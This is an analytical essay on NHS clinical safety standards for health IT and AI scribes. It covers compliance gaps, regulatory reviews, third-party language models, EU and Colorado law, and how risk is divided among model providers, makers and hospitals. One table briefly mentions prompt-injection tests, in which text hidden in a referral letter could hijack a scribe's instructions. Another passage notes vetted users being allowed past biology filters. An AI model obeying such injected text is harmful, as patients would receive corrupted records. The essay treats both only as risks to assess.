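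A missing report does not show that a system is unsafe. The maker may have tested it well, and staff may have learned to work around its faults, without anyone writing this down in the form the NHS asks for. The study had no data on how complex each system was or how many patients it affected, so it counted a missing report for a ward's equipment list the same as one for a prescribing system.

A report on file is also weak evidence of safety. The team didn't read any of the safety cases, and it acknowledges that some organisations barely alter a template, copy another trust's case or never update the report after a change. But a trust without a report has no record of who accepted the risk and why. If the scribe's omission led to an allergic reaction there, investigators would find no hazard log entry making anyone responsible for checking that doctors read the drafts.

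Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the subject. The lead author sells clinical safety services to digital health companies, and another owns a consultancy that sells them to companies and NHS bodies. The paper recommends giving clinical safety officers more training and more time for their work, which could bring such firms business. The counts came from the NHS organisations themselves, so the conflict matters more for the authors' interpretation, such as their warning that adding generative AI to this environment is "a recipe for potential disaster". They have not published the full dataset, citing the organisations' reputations, but individual replies may appear in each organisation's disclosure log.

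### Whether one report makes up for the other

With two organisations analysing the same product, one might hope that each would cover for the other's lapses. A trust that received no analysis from its supplier would have more reason to do a thorough one itself. The study's figures allow a rough test of this, if one ignores the small differences between the bases:

- Where the organisation held a manufacturer's report, it also had its own in 17.3 ÷ (17.3 + 8.7) ≈ 67% of cases.
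- Where it held no manufacturer's report, it had its own in 4.6 ÷ (4.6 + 70.1) ≈ 6% of cases.

The two reports therefore tend to be present together or missing together. Overall, organisations held a manufacturer's report for 26.0% of deployments and their own for 21.9%. If the two were unrelated, about 5.7% of deployments (0.260 × 0.219) would have both and about 58% would have neither. In fact, 17.3% had both and 70.1% had neither. The same pattern appears in all three types of organisation. For the boards, the two rates are about 53% and 11%.

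This doesn't prove that getting the supplier's report causes a trust to write its own. A trust with an active safety team will probably do both jobs, and a trust without one may do neither. Pooling figures from such trusts could show a strong association even if neither report led to the other. Poor record-keeping could have the same effect, since a trust that files nothing will appear to have neither report. But there is also a direct reason for the link, because clause 2.5.1 of DCB0160 requires a safety officer who starts on the local case to ask for evidence that the supplier complied with DCB0129.

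Whatever the cause, a trust's own safety analysis is least likely to exist where the manufacturer's is missing. This weakens the argument for dividing the work between two organisations, which depends on both doing their part. In about a third of the deployments for which a trust held the manufacturer's report, the trust had no local safety case in which to assign responsibility for the controls the manufacturer had transferred to it. In the three-quarters of deployments without a manufacturer's report, the trust may never have learned what the manufacturer expected of it.

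### Why the reports are missing

Some organisations added explanations to their replies, although the study wasn't designed to find causes. These explanations can't show how common each cause is, but several describe a routine practice rather than a single lapse.

Some organisations disagreed about which systems the standards cover. One said people often define health IT narrowly, as systems that directly manage care, such as patient records and prescribing. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that the definitions are clear. But the "real-time or near-real-time" test in later NHS guidance isn't in the original specification. A trust that reads only the guidance could in good faith list fewer systems than one that reads the specification.

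Other organisations didn't ask their suppliers for DCB0129 evidence. One respondent wrote that its purchasing process doesn't request it, "but suppliers should provide this by default", and that it keeps no record of this. NHS England's standard assessment criteria for digital products do include DCB0129, but each buyer is responsible for applying them. The boards held a manufacturer's report for about three-quarters of their systems, compared with a quarter at hospital, mental health and community trusts. The median board has three systems, so it has far fewer suppliers to ask for reports.

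The backlog is hard to clear because safety officers have too little time. A trust with 49 systems, the median for trusts outside the ambulance service, and complete documents for 12 of them would have 37 left to finish. If each took two working weeks, which is only a guess, a full-time officer working 220 days a year would need about 20 months, without reviewing any system updates. Many officers also have other jobs.

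Officers also receive little training, typically 9 to 12 hours before they qualify, much of it through self-guided online modules. In the authors' experience, a good officer needs clinical experience, an understanding of the technology and the confidence to challenge senior managers during a purchase. The study suggests that many officers lack the time or authority to do the work, although NHS England says the standards have created a "mature digital clinical safety ecosystem" with thousands of trained officers.

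Finally, no national body monitors compliance or publishes figures on it, so the researchers had to send 239 requests. A trust that skipped the work could easily go years without anyone outside the trust asking about it.

The authors argue that full compliance is still achievable, since 13 organisations reported it. Eight of those were boards, most of which have few systems. The other five were trusts, the largest of which had 50 systems. That is about the median for a trust, so the example is encouraging for smaller trusts but is little evidence that a hospital group with several hundred systems could comply fully.

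### Old systems

Many of the missing reports concern software that trusts bought long ago. One trust began its clinical safety process only in 2022 and decided to apply it to new systems and upgrades. Another reviews an old system if it causes a serious incident or is developed further. In some cases the trust had asked for the manufacturer's report, but the supplier did not have one.

The Clinical Safety Officer Council, part of a professional network run by Digital Health, published advice on this "legacy debt" in October 2024. Oskrochi and colleagues quote the Council as arguing that for old systems that have run for many years without problems, "the scale of clinical risk is likely lower". This is a reasonable basis for deciding what to assess first, because years of daily use reveal many faults and teach staff how the system behaves. A trust with one overworked safety officer would probably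 prevent more harm by assessing a scribe due to be introduced next month than a pathology system from 2009.

The authors reply that the risk is unknown, and that the absence of reported harm is poor evidence of safety. Staff often don't report software problems, and they may blame any harm on another part of a patient's care. Some faults also appear only under particular conditions. Errors in the QRISK2 calculator, for example, went undetected for about seven years of routine use. The authors also doubt that any system introduced since 2012 has gone without an update, and an update should have prompted an assessment under the change clauses.

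Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different faults. Long use is good evidence against faults that staff would notice, such as a screen that freezes or a label that prints twice, but weak evidence against a wrong calculation or an order that disappears, because users see nothing unusual. A trust could take the Council's advice for most of its old systems, but prioritise any that calculate, match or route information where staff cannot see it.

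### "Have regard to" and "must comply"

NHS England published the two standards under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and says that under the current versions health and care bodies must "have regard to" them. In English public law, a body with such a duty must consider the standard properly but may lawfully depart from it for a good reason. Oskrochi and colleagues describe a stricter duty, calling the standards legal requirements and saying that the law has required assurance since 2012.

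Two later Acts have strengthened section 250. Since 7 July 2025, the Health and Care Act 2022 has allowed an information standard to impose a duty to comply. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a power, in force since 5 February 2026, to extend that duty to IT providers. Neither change altered the force of the 2018 texts.

| | Under the 2018 versions | Under a revision that uses the new powers |
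|---|---|---|
| Health and care bodies | Must have regard to the standards | Must comply |
| IT suppliers | Face the requirement mainly through their customers' purchasing checks | Must comply, if the revised standard covers them |

The paper is therefore right that NHS bodies have a legal duty concerning the standards, but a missing safety case doesn't by itself prove that a trust broke the law. A trust might have considered DCB0160, decided that a low-risk system didn't justify a full report, and recorded its reasons. A trust that never asked whether the standard applied can't use that defence, and several replies seem to describe this situation. The authors suggest that an injured patient's lawyers could use the missing documents as evidence of recklessness. Even under the weaker duty, a trust would find it awkward to explain why it had no record of considering the standard.

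Changing the duty from "have regard to" the standards to "must comply" would end arguments over whether a trust had good reasons for not following them, but it wouldn't make anyone responsible for checking. If trusts ignore the standards because their purchasing teams have never heard of them, a stronger duty will do little until someone asks to see the safety case reports.

### Proposals for better compliance

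The focus groups in NHS England's review all wanted clinical risk management to stay mandatory and thought voluntary compliance would not be enough. They consistently found the current compliance arrangements insufficient, and called for better tracking, clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply, and closer links with existing regulatory inspections. An inspector could quickly learn a good deal by asking for the safety cases of ten systems chosen at random.

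The groups also widely supported a tiered approach, similar to the classes in medical device law, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. Some trusts already do this unofficially by counting only their main record systems. Choosing the tiers is difficult, since a heart-risk calculator inside a larger record system might look like a minor feature. Tiers based on how a fault could reach a patient would work better than tiers based on the product's size or price.

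NHS England's consultation closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England planned to publish a response on where people agreed and disagreed and how it proposed to revise the standards. It expected to deliver some changes quickly, such as new guidance and templates, and said others would need longer work with suppliers and professional bodies.

Oskrochi and colleagues propose external checks on compliance, an audit of the quality of safety cases, and better training for officers. They also want a central database of manufacturers' reports, preferably public, and a way for trusts to share local assessments and warn each other of incidents.

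The database looks like the cheapest of these options, because one manufacturer's report serves every customer. It would help trusts whose purchasing teams never asked for the report, and it would show which suppliers had none to publish. Its effect on local safety cases is harder to predict. If every trust had every manufacturer's report, and trusts wrote their own as often as those with the reports do now, the share of deployments with both documents would rise from 17% to about 67%. That is almost certainly too optimistic, because the trusts that collect the reports today probably have better safety teams. Sharing local assessments would save other trusts some work, but it carries the same risk of copying as templates do.

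### The National Commission's evidence

A second review, by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, looked at AI in particular. The MHRA set up the commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body with no statutory powers. It published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, the day before NHS England's consultation closed. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) says the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, including patients, clinicians and technology developers.

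Part of that evidence came from a public call that drew 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current regulatory framework is enough to ensure safety and performance. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure describes people with a strong interest in the subject, not the public as a whole. The Commission also used representative polling and a series of workshops with 78 members of the public, who put accuracy first and saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI.

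Patient Safety Learning, a charity, reports strong agreement among respondents that accountability shouldn't rest with one person or institution. They preferred to distribute liability across a product's life, from development to use. Patients and the public wanted a comprehensive approach that closes the present gaps, while healthcare professionals stressed that clinicians should remain accountable for clinical decisions. Healthcare providers wanted sound governance and clear organisational responsibility. Respondents also described uncertainty about who has which role, which is a practical problem for any scheme that divides duties.

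### The "shared-responsibility model"

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission recommended giving manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and other bodies distinct responsibilities for the safe use of AI. Under this "shared-responsibility model", when a manufacturer sells to a healthcare provider, the contract should set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments for deployment and use. The Commission hopes this will keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

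This is close to the responsibility agreement in IEC 80001-1, and it would add the step missing from the NHS standards, in which the deployer accepts the controls transferred to it. The contract could also require the maker to report the scribe's omission rate every quarter. The study shows that a trust can buy software without a safety case, whereas a purchase almost always needs a contract. However, lawyers can copy standard clauses as easily as safety officers copy templates, and systems already in use would keep their old terms until renewal.

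To help hospitals with their share, health departments would develop an AI readiness toolbox tailored to particular products. Providers could use it to judge whether they were ready to deploy a system and had the necessary controls. Those that shared their methods would gain access to a collection of other organisations' practices.

The Commission also wants new AI products to reach patients in stages, first under close supervision and with tight limits, perhaps at providers that can demonstrate enough AI readiness. If readiness included a complete set of local safety cases, few trusts would have qualified in early 2025. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

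The Commission also recommended stronger enforcement, including fines for manufacturers that break the law. These fines might persuade more manufacturers to produce good evidence, but they would not directly address the roughly 78% of deployments for which deploying organisations lacked their own safety case. Fining a hospital would take money from patient care, which may be one reason to prefer inspection and support for deployers.

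Responses to the model were mostly favourable. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, agreed in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations* that no single organisation can manage the safety of AI, but welcomed the emphasis on clear lines of accountability. Clear accountability is important because DCB0129 and DCB0160 already divide responsibility, and the study found that both halves of the safety assurance are usually missing.

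ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, warned about relying on human oversight. A person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already shaped or settled. A contract that merely obliged doctors to approve every draft could have this result. To protect the doctor's judgement, the trust would have to check that approval involved reading, for instance by seeding a few test drafts with errors and counting how many the doctors caught.

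Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink" and its view that professionals shouldn't be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage. But Medical Protection was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Without such changes, a contract can settle whether the maker or the trust pays, but an injured patient who sues the maker still has the same difficulty proving the claim. The Commission did recommend that the health department bring organisations together to ensure patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

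### What the government has accepted

On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). This does not yet create new duties for suppliers or hospitals. *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) reports that a full plan, with timelines and responsibilities for each recommendation, will follow by spring 2027. The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, and a consultation in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. The government also committed to improving routes to redress (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026) and to exploring staged approvals.

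Much of this programme concerns medical devices, and the ambient scribe may not be one. Under earlier NHS England guidance, a scribe that summarises probably qualified. But HTN reports that more recent MHRA guidance places some scribes outside device law if their makers intend them only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The new device guidance, staged approvals and fines might therefore not apply to the hospital trust's scribe. Its safety would then depend mainly on DCB0129, DCB0160 and the terms the trust had secured in its contract.

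## When the product is built on another company's AI model

Neither DCB0129 nor DCB0160 binds the company that trained the scribe's language model. If the model leaves the penicillin allergy out of a draft note, the scribe's maker and the trust have the safety duties, but neither can inspect or repair the model.

### The clauses on third-party products

The standards allow for manufacturers building on other companies' components. Clause 2.5 of DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to assess any third-party product in its release and report how it did so. Clause 2.6 of DCB0160 requires the deployer to assess third-party products too. Neither clause requires the component's maker to supply information, answer questions or warn anyone about a fault.

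This works fairly well for conventional software. If the scribe's maker uses another firm's database, the documentation specifies what happens to each entry, and the maker can test whether the database behaves that way. A language model has no comparable specification for what a summary must contain. It may keep an allergy from one transcript and drop it from another that differs by a few words, and even the model's provider can't give the maker a rule that predicts when an allergy will be dropped.

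The maker can still satisfy clause 2.5 by treating the model as a closed box. It runs recorded consultations through the finished scribe, counts the omissions and puts the results in its safety case report. For the maker's purposes, these results are better evidence than most of what the provider could send, because they come from the model working under the maker's own instructions. But they cover only the situations the testers thought of and the version of the model they tested.

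The trust has a harder job under clause 2.6. It has no contract with the model provider and may not know which model the scribe uses. Most trusts would probably repeat what the maker reported about the model, in which case the second assessment adds nothing. A trust could do better by testing the scribe on mock consultations that include allergies, which requires no knowledge of the model.

### Whether a model provider is a manufacturer

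Clause 3.5.3 of DCB0129 allows for a safety case report to go to "another Manufacturer", so its drafters foresaw chains of suppliers. For example, a company that sells a drug interaction checker to the makers of record systems would keep its own hazard log, appoint its own clinical safety officer and give its report to those makers. If a model provider also counted as a manufacturer, it would have to do the same for the scribe's maker.

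A manufacturer is whoever designs, assembles or adapts a health IT system, and the current wording seems to favour leaving out the model's provider. The provider did design the part of the scribe that determines what goes into the note, which is the argument for including it. But it designed a general-purpose model, and the scribe's maker turned that model into a health IT system by writing the instructions and selling the result to hospitals. Clause 4.2 also requires a clinical scope and intended use, which would be an odd requirement for a company whose customers include insurers and software firms.

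Similarly, under device law, a product's intended purpose depends on the claims in its instructions, labelling and promotional materials, according to MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). The use of a particular technology does not by itself determine it. If the NHS standards followed the same approach, it would be much harder to exclude a provider that advertised a version of its model for writing clinical notes than one that sold only general access.

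NHS England could also write a narrower duty for model providers into a revised standard, since the law now allows information standards to bind IT providers. This looks unlikely in the near term, given how its consultation is designed. NHS England told respondents that changes to the specifications would probably come from answers to the second part of the questionnaire. Its questions about third-party systems, risks that transfer across systems, and AI are in the third part, which covers implementation guidance and wider support. On AI, NHS England asked only whether the guidance should extend to it, and guidance can't bind model providers.

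### What NHS England asks of suppliers and trusts

NHS England first published guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025. By June, Alec Price-Forbes, its national chief clinical information officer, was warning that many widely used scribes didn't comply with it. His notice, quoted in The Medical Republic's *NHS drops ‘medical device’ bomb on AI scribes in UK*, said that individuals and organisations had adopted these scribes through free trials or direct purchases. Any scribe that produced summaries had to be registered as a class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class.

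The warning also stated that liability for a non-compliant scribe would rest with the local trust, the general practice or individual clinicians, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). Digital Health's *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* reports that the British Medical Association told general practitioners they had to assure a scribe's safety even if it came bundled with other IT tools. A practice might therefore take on a scribe, and the model behind it, without choosing either. SSLMCs, a committee that represents local general practitioners, thought it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer and wanted the regional health board to fund a shared one.

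NHS England opened its registry of scribe suppliers in January 2026 with 19 companies. By 8 October, the *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30. NHS England's procurement notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), last edited in February 2026, sets out the terms for joining. The third version of the scribe guidance and NHS England's letter to chief executives, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), both dated 29 July 2026, add to what trusts should do.

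| Document | What the supplier should provide | What the trust should do | What it covers about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry notice | Safety and data protection evidence, demonstration videos, proof of benefit in the NHS | Make its own checks, since NHS England looks only for missing documents | A written response on "model accuracy and control, boundaries and bias" |
| Scribe guidance, version 3 | Its DCB0129 report, evidence on error and omission rates, safeguards against unintended uses | Complete DCB0160, train staff, monitor accuracy independently of the supplier | Loss of control over externally hosted models, and the "black-box nature" of third-party AI products |
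| Letter to chief executives | No separate list | Set clear accountability and secure contract rights to monitor, audit and manage changes | Contract rights should apply at "AI model update milestones" |

The request for omission rates is the most useful of these in the case of the missing allergy. NHS England suggests that the evidence include validation by prospective users such as clinicians. A trust that insisted on a separate omission rate for allergies would learn more about its risk than it could from any description of the model.

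The same guidance has a long list of questions for clarifying what a scribe does. They cover the microphone, whether the summary extracts the speaker's words or composes new text, and whether users can edit the result. None is about which company's model writes the note. The registry lists the companies that sell scribes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them, although Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* says that scribes commonly use the same models as ChatGPT and Claude. If a model developed a fault, NHS England could not tell from the published list which of the 30 suppliers used it.

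The MHRA's July decision to leave scribes that only summarise outside device law also reduced supervision of their suppliers. Device law requires suppliers to monitor their products after sale, and the registry had required evidence of that monitoring as well as class 1 registration. Suppliers of these scribes no longer have that duty under device law, but DCB0129 still requires them to handle safety incidents.

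The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that responsibility for omissions will now fall more heavily on individual clinicians and trusts. The college calls scribes "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include. This fits the allergy example, since dropping a passing remark is a judgement about relevance even if the maker advertises the product as a typing aid. The MHRA answers that a product's purpose is what counts, and that the clinician checks the summary before saving it. The decision therefore depends on the clinician's check, which is the same control that the maker transfers to the trust.

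### How often a summary leaves something out

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured such errors in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. In 18 experiments that varied the instructions and the workflow, doctors compared consultation transcripts with the notes GPT-4 had drafted from them. They labelled an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

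| Type of error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content in the note | 12,999 note sentences | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Content omitted from the note | 49,590 transcript sentences | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of errors) |

Invented sentences were more likely than omitted ones to be major errors, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major inventions. Major omissions affected about 0.58% of transcript sentences (286 ÷ 49,590). At that rate, consultations of 100 sentences would produce, on average, more than one major omission for every two notes.

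That average includes results from instructions the team tried and discarded, so it is not the error rate of a product on sale. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a scribe company now on the NHS registry, so they had an interest in showing that their method made notes safer. GPT-4 is an old model. The study didn't report a separate rate for allergies or test how many errors a busy doctor would catch.

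The more lasting result is that refining the instructions and the workflow reduced major errors below the rates earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. A large part of the omission rate therefore depended on choices the scribe's maker controls. The model's provider could not publish a single omission rate that would hold for every scribe built on the model, even if it wanted to help.

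### A hazard log and a system card

Model providers publish test results, mostly in system cards, which are reports they issue when they release a new model. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 is a fairly favorable example to compare with the scribe's hazard log because it has a section on health. OpenAI has since released newer models, and a maker would need the card for the model it uses.

| What the hazard log needs | What the GPT-5 card supplies |
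|---|---|
| How often a summary omits an allergy the patient mentioned | No figure |
| How often a note contains something nobody said | Rates of factual error in answers to general questions |
| How well the model handles clinical material | Scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against criteria written by doctors |
| Whether errors are more common for some patients | Scores on exam questions translated into several languages, but nothing on accents or speech disorders |
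| Whether text in a referral letter could hijack the scribe's instructions | Results of tests with hostile instructions hidden in the input |
| Which human check the result depends on | No check specific to clinical notes |

A relevant test may still be of little use in a hazard log. GPT-5's reasoning version, for example, scored 46.2% on the hardest part of HealthBench, well ahead of its predecessor. That figure is the share of available points it earned under doctors' criteria, across many kinds of answer. It doesn't mean the model fails 53.8% of the time, and nobody can convert it into missed allergies per 1,000 consultations. The scribe's maker might reasonably use the score to choose between models, but not to fill in the hazard log's likelihood column.

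OpenAI didn't write the card for this purpose. Much of it concerns deliberate misuse and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, which the model provider can assess but a hospital can't. The product's maker is better placed than the model provider to measure omissions. A sensible division of the work would have the model provider concentrate on facts that only it can know.

One such fact is whether the model's training data included the transcripts that makers use for testing. Researchers have published sets of mock consultations, and a model trained on them might summarise them better than new conversations. The maker would then underestimate the omission rate without having done anything wrong. The provider could also say whether it had found in its own tests that the model loses details from the middle of long inputs. If it had, the maker would know to test long appointments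 separately.

### The EU AI Act's information duties

The European Union requires model providers themselves to share information. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The Act doesn't govern an English trust, but a provider that sells the same model in the EU and England has to prepare the information anyway.

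In July 2026 the EU delayed part of the Act through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* dates as in force from 27 July. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, a category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The timetable is now:

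| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, including Article 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers of the EU's AI Office to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems embedded in products |

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model provider to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. This duty applies whether or not the finished system is high-risk, so a scribe maker in the EU can already rely on it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

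Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system that can use it, the acceptable use policy, the maximum size of inputs, the technical means of connecting to it, and the type and origin of the training data. This would help the scribe's maker with a few entries in its log. For example, the maker could tell from the maximum input size whether a long consultation might not fit.

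The annex does not list test results. Providers of models with systemic risk must record their evaluation results under Annex XI, but that file is for the AI Office and national authorities. A scribe maker could argue that it can't understand the model's "limitations" without knowing how often the model's summaries lose information, and the general wording of Article 53 gives that argument some support. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers also commit to answering requests for such information, normally within 14 days. Neither Article 53 nor the code requires providers to run new tests.

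For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) goes further and requires a written agreement between the company that makes the system and any third party that supplies a component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. It resembles the responsibility agreement in IEC 80001-1, except that the law requires it. The model provider would have to negotiate with a small scribe company, something the company could not otherwise expect.

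Article 26 sets the deployer's duties. A hospital using a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor how the system works, and tell the maker about serious incidents. This works well with Article 25(4) because information about limitations can pass from the model provider to the hospital, and incident reports can pass from the hospital to the maker. The Act doesn't clearly require the maker to forward those reports to the model provider, though the maker may have included this in the written agreement.

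A scribe that only drafts notes is probably not high-risk, so these two articles might never apply to it. One that suggested diagnoses could be high-risk because of its status as a medical device. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on the maker's obligations if it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. A hospital could take on those obligations if it bought a general dictation tool and set it to rank patients by urgency.

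### Colorado's division of duties

Colorado has also divided duties between developers and deployers, and has already changed how it does so. Its 2024 AI Act required both to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to document their systems, and deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of each system. The state postponed the Act, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

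The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations and the human review the tool needs, and must notify them of material updates. Deployers must tell people that such a tool is in use, explain decisions that go against them, and let them correct the data and have a person review the decision. The new law drops the broader duties of care and impact assessment.

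The developer's list is closer than Annex XII to what a hazard log needs, because it includes limitations and human review. But it doesn't solve the problem for the scribe, because drafting a note is probably not the kind of decision the law covers. The law also focuses on the person affected by a decision, who can ask for a review. A patient whose allergy is missing from the record has no decision to contest and no reason to suspect anything is wrong.

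### A part built for an unknown car

Car makers have faced a version of the model provider's problem for years. A chip company may design a processor before it knows whether a customer will put it in the brakes or the windscreen wipers. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". Its method has four steps:

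1. The supplier assumes what the part will do, which safety requirements it must meet and how strict they should be, on a scale from A to D.
2. It designs and tests the part against those assumed requirements.
3. It delivers the part with its assumptions in writing, usually in a safety manual.
4. The integrator, which builds the part into a vehicle system, checks each assumption against the real design. If one is false, the integrator must show that the difference doesn't matter, or else change the system or have the part changed.

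For instance, a chip supplier might assume that a separate timer will detect a frozen processor and put the brakes into a safe state. The supplier states this assumption in the manual, and the brake maker must confirm that its design includes the timer. The assumption is a transferred control, but the fourth step adds a confirmation that the NHS standards don't require.

A model provider could write similar assumptions for a family of tasks, such as summarising conversations, without knowing anything about a particular hospital:

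| Assumption the provider might state | Who would check it | Whether it holds for the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| A person who heard the conversation reads the summary before anyone relies on it | The trust | Only if doctors have time to read |
| The transcript is no longer than those the provider tested | The maker | Usually, but perhaps not for a long family meeting |
| The maker has measured omissions using its own instructions | The maker | Only if it has run enough tests |
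| A separate safeguard covers any fact whose omission could kill | The maker and the trust | Partly, since a second check of the transcript can't find a remark the microphone missed |

The first assumption is more precise than the usual advice to check AI output. The doctor who approves the note was in the room and can remember the allergy, but the colleague who prescribes from it weeks later was not there. If the maker added a feature that summarised a year of old notes for a new doctor, nobody reading the summary would have heard the conversations. A maker that had to check the assumption for each new feature would notice the problem before release.

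Satisfying the third assumption would take a lot of test data. Suppose the maker wants to show that its scribe drops fewer than 1 in 100 of the allergies that patients mention. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no omissions in 300 independent tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 tests without an omission would support the claim with 95% confidence. If patients mention an allergy in one consultation in ten, the maker needs about 3,000 recordings to find 300 examples. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, it would need about ten times as many. A provider could help all its scribe customers by supplying a large set of test conversations that it had kept out of the model's training data.

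The comparison with chips fails at the second step, where the chip company designs its processor to meet the assumed requirement and can show that it does. Model providers don't generally train a general-purpose model to meet a limit on omitted allergies, so their manual would list what customers must do but offer few guarantees about the model. The product maker's instructions also change how the model behaves, as the Tortus researchers found, whereas a brake maker can't change a processor's basic arithmetic by describing the task differently.

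A provider could partly fix this with a narrower promise. It could publish omission rates for a fixed set of conversations and a reference set of instructions, and promise to repeat the test for every version it sells. If the maker ran the same test and its scribe omitted far more than the published rate, the maker would know to check its own instructions first. This would be practical for summarising, translation and a few other common tasks, but not for everything a general-purpose model can do.

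If the provider's manual only told customers to verify every output, the scribe's maker would have nothing to test, because that instruction applies to any model. Broad assumptions like this would be easier to write and legally safer for the provider. The maker could copy the instruction into its own safety case report as a condition of use, and the trust could copy it into a training slide. The doctor would still have only four minutes to read the note at the end of the clinic, even though each company had passed on the assumption correctly.

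## Which risks a model provider can pass to deployers

A trust that buys the scribe takes on the risk of a missing allergy and any other risk that the scribe's maker and the model provider leave to their customers. Some of these risks belong with the trust, but others don't because it can neither judge nor control them.

Neither NHS standard has a rule for telling the two kinds apart. The test below is a new proposal, not an established legal or engineering rule. A deployer can meaningfully accept a risk only if it meets three conditions:

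1. It can estimate the risk, from its own records or from figures that somebody else supplies.
2. It can refuse the product, or reduce the risk to a level it will tolerate.
3. It answers to the people who bear the risk.

A trust that fails the first condition is accepting an unknown risk. A small practice that has to accept the product as supplied fails the second, so its signature only acknowledges the risk. The third condition is needed because an organisation can easily worry too little about a danger to people who have no power over the organisation.

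If a deployer fails the test, the provider is the right body to accept the risk only if it meets the same three conditions. For some risks, the provider fails the third condition too.

### Four risks put to the test

| Risk | Can the deployer estimate it? | Can it refuse or reduce it? | Does it answer to those at risk? | Who should accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose in a note | Yes, with error rates from the maker | Usually, though a small practice may have little choice | Yes | The deployer, with the maker accepting the total across its customers |
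| Biased triage | Not from its own data alone | Partly | Yes, but patients may never know they were affected | The deployer, once somebody has measured the bias |
| A model helping an outsider build a weapon | No | No | No | The provider, with a public check |
| An agent harming a third party | Only in part | It can limit what the agent has access to | Only if the third party sues | The provider for the model's behaviour, the deployer for the permissions it grants |

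Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 15 mg of methotrexate a week and the scribe's draft note lists 50 mg. If the scribe makes such an error in one note in 2,000, a trust that compared 500 notes with their transcripts would have about a 78% chance of finding none (0.9995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78), so it needs the maker's figures from much larger tests. With those figures, the trust can do a lot to reduce the risk. It might have the scribe leave doses blank for the doctor to type, or check that its prescribing software flags unusual doses.

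Bias in triage is harder for a deployer to detect. Suppose a trust uses a model to sort referral letters by urgency, and the model ranks 5% of urgent patients too low in general but 10% of those who need an interpreter. If the trust receives 20,000 referrals a year, one in ten is urgent, and one in twenty urgent patients needs an interpreter, it sees 100 urgent patients a year who need one. With a standard statistical test, it would need about 200 of these patients, or two years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten similar trusts that pooled their data would need about ten weeks. Somebody would also have to follow up the patients the model ranked low to find out which were urgent. The trust could avoid the bias by having a doctor read every letter, but then it would gain little from the tool.

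A hospital meets none of the three conditions for taking on the weapon risk. It has no expertise in how much a model helps a would-be poisoner, and refusing to buy the scribe would not stop the outsider, who could reach the same model through another product. One partial exception involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and lets some trusted users bypass the filters that block dangerous biology. Its record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes vetting these users for trustworthiness and a beneficial purpose. A vaccine laboratory with an exemption can control which of its staff use the unfiltered model, so it can reasonably take on that part of the risk.

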